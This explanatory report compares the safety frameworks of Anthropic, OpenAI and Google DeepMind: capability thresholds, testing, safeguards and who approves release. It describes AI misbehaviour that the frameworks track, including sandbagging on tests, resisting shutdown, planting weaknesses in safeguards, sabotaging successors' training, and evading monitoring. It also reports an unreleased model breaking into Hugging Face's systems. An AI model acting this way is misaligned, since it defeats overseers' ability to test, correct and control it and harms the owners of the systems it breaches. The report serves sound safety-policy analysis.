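# Safety thresholds for releasing AI models: what developers' frameworks cover and what they leave out

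## How a safety threshold becomes a condition for release

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer commits in advance to what it will do if one of its models becomes dangerously capable. The developer lists abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. It tests its models for those abilities and promises to put certain safeguards in place before development or release continues. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those safeguards are required. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them in their laws, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

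Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) credited the approach to Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals, which later became METR. The policy was concerned with damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It arranged safeguards in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May the next year.

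Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made similar promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold. Four more companies joined later. Twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

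Developers often revise these frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. Anthropic removed the promise to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026.

### The if-then commitment

The frameworks use different terms but mostly share one conditional form. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes it roughly this way: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays until they are. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can both agree to the commitment. The first group expects it to bring safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little more than some testing.

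The developer first identifies a path to severe harm. In the Carnegie example, a person with no relevant training wants to build a chemical or biological weapon and uses a model in place of the expert adviser they would otherwise need. The developer then asks which ability that path depends on. Google DeepMind defined its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause harm along such a path. In the weapons example, the ability is something like giving a malicious beginner back-and-forth advice until they have a substantial chance of success.

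Testing for that ability is the hard part. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give beginners some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. The difference between the groups would be the uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do the harmful thing. Researchers can run a version with a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, but it is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert stand in for the model over chat, see which steps beginners get stuck on, and use the transcripts to write quicker tests. Most often, developers just ask the model questions about biology or chemistry.

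The question sets are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but passing them doesn't show that it would be one. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, and that the same tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

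Scores can also understate a model's ability if the testers prompt it badly or withhold useful tools, or overstate it if the model memorised similar questions in training.

To leave a safety margin, the developer sets an alert level far enough below the threshold that a model should not pass from one to the other between two rounds of tests. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). OpenAI planned in the beta version of its framework to test whenever effective compute more than doubled.

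Once a model sets off the alert, the developer applies two broad kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief who has the weights can undo any refusals the developer trained into the model. Deployment measures govern use and include training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, monitoring for misuse and limiting who gets access. A red team, whose job is to break the safeguards, then tries to get dangerous help from the model.

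Developers draw on the red team's findings to judge residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Some present this judgement as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer then decides whether to release, restrict or wait. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no established mechanism for anyone else to validate this decision before release.

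### Training, internal use and public release

A developer can set conditions on training a model, on using it internally and, last, on releasing it to the public. Harm can occur before release if a spy steals the weights of an unfinished model, an employee misuses a finished one, or the model does something nobody wanted inside the company's systems. Anthropic therefore separated "containment risks", which come from possessing a powerful model, from "deployment risks", which come from using it, and counted use by its own staff as deployment. It used containment risks to decide whether training could continue and deployment risks to decide whether anyone could use the model.

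Under OpenAI's beta framework, which rated models after safeguards were applied, the company could release a model only if it was rated "medium" or below and develop it further only if it was rated "high" or below. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include conditions for halting release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

Two events from 2026 show developers holding back models at different stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long-running tasks, which failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access, all within the company. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that Anthropic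 had stopped general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, has separate safeguards for each stage: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what risk is left

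A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, while a propensity is how often it behaves a certain way. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing blackmail letter but almost never do so.

Most thresholds concern capability, which makes sense for misuse. Refusal training changes what a model tends to do, its propensity, but may leave the ability intact, so an attacker who gets around the refusals, or steals the weights and removes the refusals, can use the full capability. Propensity matters more when there is no attacker and the model acts by itself over long stretches. A test of ability alone could have missed the failures in OpenAI's internal trial, which were failures of behaviour. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define their risk tiers by capability and allows them to add propensity.

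Residual risk depends on both of these and on everything around the model, including who has access and how quickly someone notices abuse. OpenAI's beta handled this by running the same tests on versions of the model with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards set the level of security, and the results with them determined whether the model could be released. In the section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, Anthropic argues first that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, then that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and then that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm, before giving an overall assessment.

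### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a biology test of 200 questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. The developer's experts guess that a model scoring 75% could give a beginner dangerous amounts of help, and they set the alert level at 60%.

In March the model gets 116 questions right, or 58%, which triggers no alert, so work continues. The standard error on a score like this is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the two-point gap between the score and the alert level could easily be luck. A more careful developer would have written its rule to allow for this error. The company then retrains the model for three months to improve its scientific reasoning. In June the model gets 134 right, or 67%, which triggers the alert. The score has risen nine points since March, but the margin was wide enough that the alert came while the model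 was still eight points short of 75%.

The company must now pause training until the model's weights have stronger security, and only a small team within the company may use the model.

The next test is slower. Eighty volunteers with no laboratory experience attempt a harmless stand-in task. Of the 40 who have only a search engine, 4 (10%) succeed. Of the 40 who also have the model, with its refusals switched off, 11 (27.5%) succeed. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to about 34 percentage points, a range that includes both trivial and very serious help. The company can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, so it acts as if it has.

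The developer adds refusal training and a filter on questions and answers. The model now refuses every plain request for dangerous help. This shows the model's propensity, but it offers little reassurance because a real attacker would not ask plainly. The red team makes 500 attempts using every trick it knows and gets a useful answer in 6 of them, or 1.2%.

If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, the overall risk depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes fifty has a chance of 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%, of getting through at least once. If the company spots the attempts and closes the account after five, the chance falls to 1 − 0.988⁵, or about 6%. But closing the account only helps if the attacker can't open another.

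The company had decided beforehand to accept at most a 10% chance that a determined attacker gets through. An open release far exceeds that limit because anyone can start again with a new email address, but a release restricted to laboratories whose identity the company has checked stays within it. The company therefore releases the model to those laboratories in September and withholds it from everyone else until it has a filter that lets through no more than about 1 attempt in 475.

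Almost every number that mattered here was somebody's choice or guess, including the 75%, the 60%, the fifty attempts and the 10%. The invented company is also more explicit than real ones about how much risk it will accept. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative limit on risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use.

### Persuasion and manipulation

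Biology suits this procedure fairly well because everyone agrees that the end product is a weapon. Influence over people fits less well, and developers have not agreed on whether to cover it or what to call it. OpenAI's beta framework had a "persuasion" category, which the company dropped in April 2025, while Google's current framework has one called "harmful manipulation".

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. For example, a smoker asks a chatbot whether sixty is too late to quit, the chatbot accurately explains how the risks fall after quitting, and the smoker quits. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, as when a companion chatbot falsely tells a lonely user that it will be deleted tonight unless he upgrades his subscription,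 and he pays.

Those two cases are easy. Now suppose the chatbot shows the smoker a photograph of a diseased lung. The picture is genuine and it bears on the decision, so anyone who thinks manipulation requires deception will call it fair. It also works mainly through disgust, and the chatbot may have picked it over a table of figures for exactly that reason, so anyone who thinks manipulation means bypassing judgement has grounds to object. A third person might want to know about the smoker. The same picture could inform one person and prey on the anxiety of another. Nor does it settle much that quitting is good for the smoker, because people disagree about whether influence for someone's own benefit can still be manipulation. (I think most people would say it can, if the chatbot lied.)

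The frameworks and the writing about them further blur the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI's beta framework placed its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) under persuasion. METR describes "advanced persuasion" as a capability for large-scale manipulation, such as malicious election interference. The distinction matters for testing because developers can assess persuasion by measuring how much people's views change, but to assess manipulation they must also judge how the model changed them.

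## What the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google frameworks cover and require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had not published a replacement by early December, so version 2 is still current.

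OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The two documents overlap, but they differ in how they define serious harm and in whether they include manipulation among the serious risks.

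### How each company arranges its thresholds

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two groups. One group, the Tracked Categories, has thresholds that trigger safeguards and covers three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no real precedent.

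OpenAI's Research Categories are abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet its five criteria for tracking, one of which is that it can measure them. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, which is performing differently on safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
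- undermining safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in the code that implements them
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI promises to study these, and a few already affect its procedures. For instance, if a model sandbags, the company can find a way of testing that overcomes this or replace the test score with a cautious upper estimate.

Google DeepMind's main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, concern severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened their definitions in September 2025 to pick out the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels beneath them, for harm that is significant but not severe. So far there are only two of these lower levels, one for weapons and one for models that might evade human oversight. (Google's "tracked" levels are its lower tier, whereas OpenAI's "tracked" categories are its most important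 ones.)

Anthropic has four thresholds: non-novel chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, it lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and the safeguards it thinks every leading developer would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, though it accepts some further obligations that depend on what its competitors do. The recommendations are often much stricter than the plans, so anyone who reads them as promises will overestimate what Anthropic has committed to.

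### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this threshold high on purpose and deals with lesser harms through its other policies. OpenAI's legal document sets a far lower threshold, which covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

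Anthropic no longer gives a figure for the scale of harm its policy covers. Its 2023 policy addressed roughly the same scale of damage as OpenAI's framework, but the current one describes catastrophic risk in words, as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A footnote on novel weapons comes closest to a number, referring to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm, but its capability levels don't specify a number of deaths or dollars for either.

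A numerical threshold for harm makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that a borderline case didn't count. But its use is limited, because nobody can forecast the death toll of an attack that hasn't happened. In practice, the developers test models for abilities and then judge what harm those abilities could lead to.

### Which risks each framework covers

The three frameworks overlap most on biological and chemical weapons and on automated AI research. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic does not.

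| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked Category | Three tiers | Critical level and lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research Category | Named, but no specific tiers | Part of the weapons levels |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked Category | Three tiers | Critical level |
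| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned models or loss of control | Threshold | Several Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Lower tracked level; also part of the reason for the AI research levels |
| Manipulation or persuasion | No threshold | Excluded | Named, but no tiers | Exploratory critical level |
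| Discrimination; child sexual exploitation | No threshold | No threshold | Not named | No threshold |

Other large developers have mostly chosen from the same list. In the frameworks they published in February 2025, Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, Amazon added automated AI research, and Microsoft added advanced autonomy (the ability to complete expert-level tasks unaided). Only a minority of developers list harms such as discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

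### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds concern help to people with nearly the same level of training. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives meaningful help to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons concerns significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and it covers obtaining and using a weapon as well as making one. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and considers whether the model's help adds to the expected harm at a severe scale in a set of reference scenarios.

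All three companies compare new models with a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023. If developers compared each model only with last year's, a series of small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any single model crossing the threshold.

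The higher thresholds cover weapons that don't exist yet. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. It also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can make a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved.

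Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons considers a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. Today, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design, test, produce and spread a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it instead of the specialist. Google DeepMind has no separate level for novel weapons.

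The testing procedure is poorly suited to nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved them to its Research Categories in 2025 because much of the knowledge needed to build one is classified, and a builder would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. Company researchers can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

### Cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice. At the Critical level, a model with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

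An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and objected to its reliance on automation, since a model might make human hackers far more dangerous before it could replace them. It also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Less than a year and a half after the framework came out, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold.

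Google DeepMind's framework has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. The definition specifies how bad the consequences must be, but not whether the model automates the attack or advises the attacker. This avoids the objection to OpenAI's wording, but gives testers less to look for.

### Automated AI research

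Anthropic's fourth threshold covers AI that can replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

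Anthropic's models would cross the threshold if they could substitute for its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A dramatic acceleration in the pace of AI progress would also cross it, if automation were probably the cause.

Dramatic acceleration means "double the rate of progress", and Anthropic illustrates this with some arithmetic. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers train with 3 times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power go 3 times as far. The effective scale of training then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and since the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. (Doubling the 9 to get 18 would be a much smaller acceleration.)

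The company measures the doubling against two rates of progress without significant AI contributions to research: the rate it would have expected, and the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster progress.

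Anthropic has clarified this definition more than once. Version 3.0 described compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the progress itself. That is harder, because twice as much input to research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Version 3.4 addressed a case in which AI tools only prevent a slowdown. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to 3-fold growth a year without the tools, but they keep it at the usual 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years of 3-fold growth make 9-fold growth. Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, because progress is no faster than before. It reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to speed up, as long as the slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling out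 the help from AI. That seems a fair reading of "acceleration", but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the research without meeting this part of the test. The part about replacing the whole research staff would have to cover that case. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI has an earlier level, High, as a warning. A model reaches High for AI self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The level is Critical when OpenAI has a superhuman research-scientist agent, or when a model produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

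A fivefold speed-up is a much bigger change than a twofold one. If growth in 2024 had been 9-fold, the yearly rate Anthropic uses, five times that pace would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, growth in a year, while twice the pace would mean 81-fold. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines and OpenAI counts generations of models.

Google DeepMind has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that researches how to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. The company can judge both partly from its own experience, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does. With weapons, a determined attacker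 might work harder than the testers to draw out a dangerous ability.

A company that waits to observe acceleration learns of it only after it has begun. For this reason, OpenAI calls its fivefold test a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator, the superhuman agent. Anthropic's framework lets it act on acceleration it expects but has not yet observed. Google's acceleration level, read literally, requires the acceleration to have happened.

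### Misaligned models

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are at least moderately able to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. The danger is irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks that, in the near term, such sabotage is most likely inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about whether they are safe. A model could therefore meet the threshold without further training if a company gave it more access.

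Google DeepMind instead uses one of its lower tracked levels. A model reaches that level when it has both situational awareness (the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment) and enough stealth to get around basic oversight. The test is whether the company can still rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control if no further safeguards were added. Once the company can't rule that out, it must carry out periodic assessments that include risky uses inside Google.

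In its legal document, OpenAI groups these dangers under loss of control and divides them into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier deceives people only in narrow scenarios where testers prompt it heavily. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the top tier, the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion, which makes this tier difficult to test for. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

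### Manipulation

Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. The threshold, which it labels exploratory, applies to models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations enough to add to severe harm.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework excludes persuasion because, in OpenAI's view, it doesn't fit the criteria. A year later, in its document for regulators, OpenAI named harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and mentioned influence operations and election interference. Harmful manipulation is the only one of the four without tiers, so OpenAI has not said what a model would have to be able to do to change the company's response. OpenAI wrote that it was still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing before it.

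Anthropic's policy mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do by itself. For example, evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users can form part of the argument that it is safe in high-stakes settings. No threshold covers a political campaign that uses an obedient model to mislead voters. Anthropic leaves risks outside the policy to its usage rules and its research on the effects of AI on society.

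### What a company must do when a model reaches a threshold

When a model reaches the High level in any category, OpenAI must strengthen the security around it. For biology and chemistry, and for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, before large-scale use inside the company, it must also have safeguards against the model itself acting on harmful aims. Self-improvement requires only the stronger security.

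For all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. The 2025 document didn't specify any. OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it had published no new version when it classified Astra at that level in September 2026.

OpenAI's framework gives much more detail for the High level. OpenAI can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help because the model refuses even when they try to trick it, because monitoring catches them before they do unacceptable damage, or because only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk that a model pursues bad aims of its own, OpenAI can argue that the model can't act independently, reliably follows good values or instructions, works under effective supervision, or lacks the access it would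 need.

OpenAI also changed how it checks such arguments. The beta framework's method was to rerun the capability tests with safeguards turned on. OpenAI now calls that method flawed and tests each safeguard separately, for example by measuring how often monitors miss a harmful request. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

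Google DeepMind bases its security requirements on a scale from the research organisation RAND, in which higher levels protect model weights against stronger attackers. All three of its misuse levels require what it calls Security Level 2+. This is RAND's second level with added protections against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, such as background checks on staff, searches for tampering in the training data, and teams that watch for intrusions around the clock. Google DeepMind decided against requiring a higher level for cyberattack misuse because it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model, and it thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

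Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for AI research capabilities than for others, with Security Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and Level 4 for one that can automate whole research teams. Its reason is that a thief could use such a model to build even more powerful ones. It says Level 4 will be of little use unless the whole industry adopts it.

Anthropic also thinks novel weapons and automated research will probably require roughly Level 4 security, but it lists this as a recommendation for the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 safeguards to a wider range of uses. Those safeguards include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, controlled exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters. Anthropic also plans to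 identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them.

The gap between Anthropic's own plan and the industry-wide recommendation is widest for automated research. The recommended standard is a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument must also cover insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic's plan consists of steps it can take without knowing whether they will be enough: ambitious security research; comprehensive logs of its AI development, which it would use AI to check for trouble; systematic checks of how its models behave; and better internal attempts to break its safeguards.

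### How a test result leads to a decision

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Each critical level has an alert threshold below it.

When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind and its advisers judge how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan, which will usually involve adding safeguards. If they conclude that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from that level, they can change the alert threshold instead. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it means an alert commits the company only to analysing the risk and writing a plan.

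OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are inconclusive, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for further work, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, along with the best additional tools they have. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people may eventually get the model to do. The final finding is a judgement based on all the evidence, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

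Anthropic stopped using fixed tests in October 2024, saying that its best tests changed too often and that old ones might miss new dangers. It now says it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. It relies on strong arguments for safety, and admits that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. A fixed score would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would lose much of its value once models became too capable for the test.

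### Who decides, and how much risk they may accept

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders appoint the group's members and can decide without it. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. For release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI doesn't define with a number.

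Google DeepMind assigns approval to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee. It does set out its rule for accepting risk in more detail than OpenAI. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company considers the risk acceptable. If it reaches a misuse level, two conditions apply:

- Before external release, safeguards must have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can already do, and how often similar misuse has occurred.
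- For release or further development, security must meet the recommended level, or the company must judge the existing security adequate. It may do so if, for instance, its security matches what others apply to similar models. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

At a critical level, but not at the lower tracked levels, Google DeepMind must also support its assessment of residual risk with a safety case. For the AI research levels, the condition on residual risk also covers risky uses inside Google.

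The rule lists what the company must weigh, but the outcome depends on what counts as "acceptable", which the rule doesn't fix. The second condition is also loose, because a company can meet it by matching its competitors' security even if theirs is weak. No capability level by itself requires Google DeepMind to stop training, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt until new safeguards exist.

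Anthropic makes its decisions through Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, as well as any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. At a minimum, the report must include any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

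Each report must set out how harm could occur, the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, the safeguards in place, and the absolute risk that remains. Anthropic must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This question differs from OpenAI's because a company could find a substantial remaining risk and still go ahead if it thought the benefits were large enough.

The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve the report and make the final decisions on development and release. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both give explicit approval.

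At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete report. The public gets a redacted version, and Anthropic must disclose when it has removed something. Anthropic intends to make outside review normal, but must complete one in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The second is when the trust requests a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost unredacted copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the decision publicly but cannot block it.

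### OpenAI's new rules since August 2026

OpenAI has been adding requirements outside the Preparedness Framework while it rewrites the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, points to early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. It also points to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do.

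The new monitoring examines a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin put the extra computing power needed at about 20%. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on any model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. This rule applies well below the Critical level, the only level at which the 2025 framework requires safeguards against harm from the model during development.

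OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI is working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

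## The case for limiting thresholds to a few severe, measurable risks

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave persuasion out of the frameworks that can delay a release. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy for sixteen months before the company dropped persuasion. People who favour a short list of risks can point out that the persuasion ratings had little effect.

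### Persuasion as a tracked risk, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI (2023) defined the persuasion category as the risk of convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through fixed content or conversation. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as talking to voters one at a time or making a highly polished podcast. OpenAI's main worry was that a model could produce persuasive content, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost. It therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

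| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why OpenAI set the level there | What the rule allowed if the rating held with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect | Release |
| Medium | About as persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams | Release |
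| High | About as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections | Further development, but no release |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Neither |

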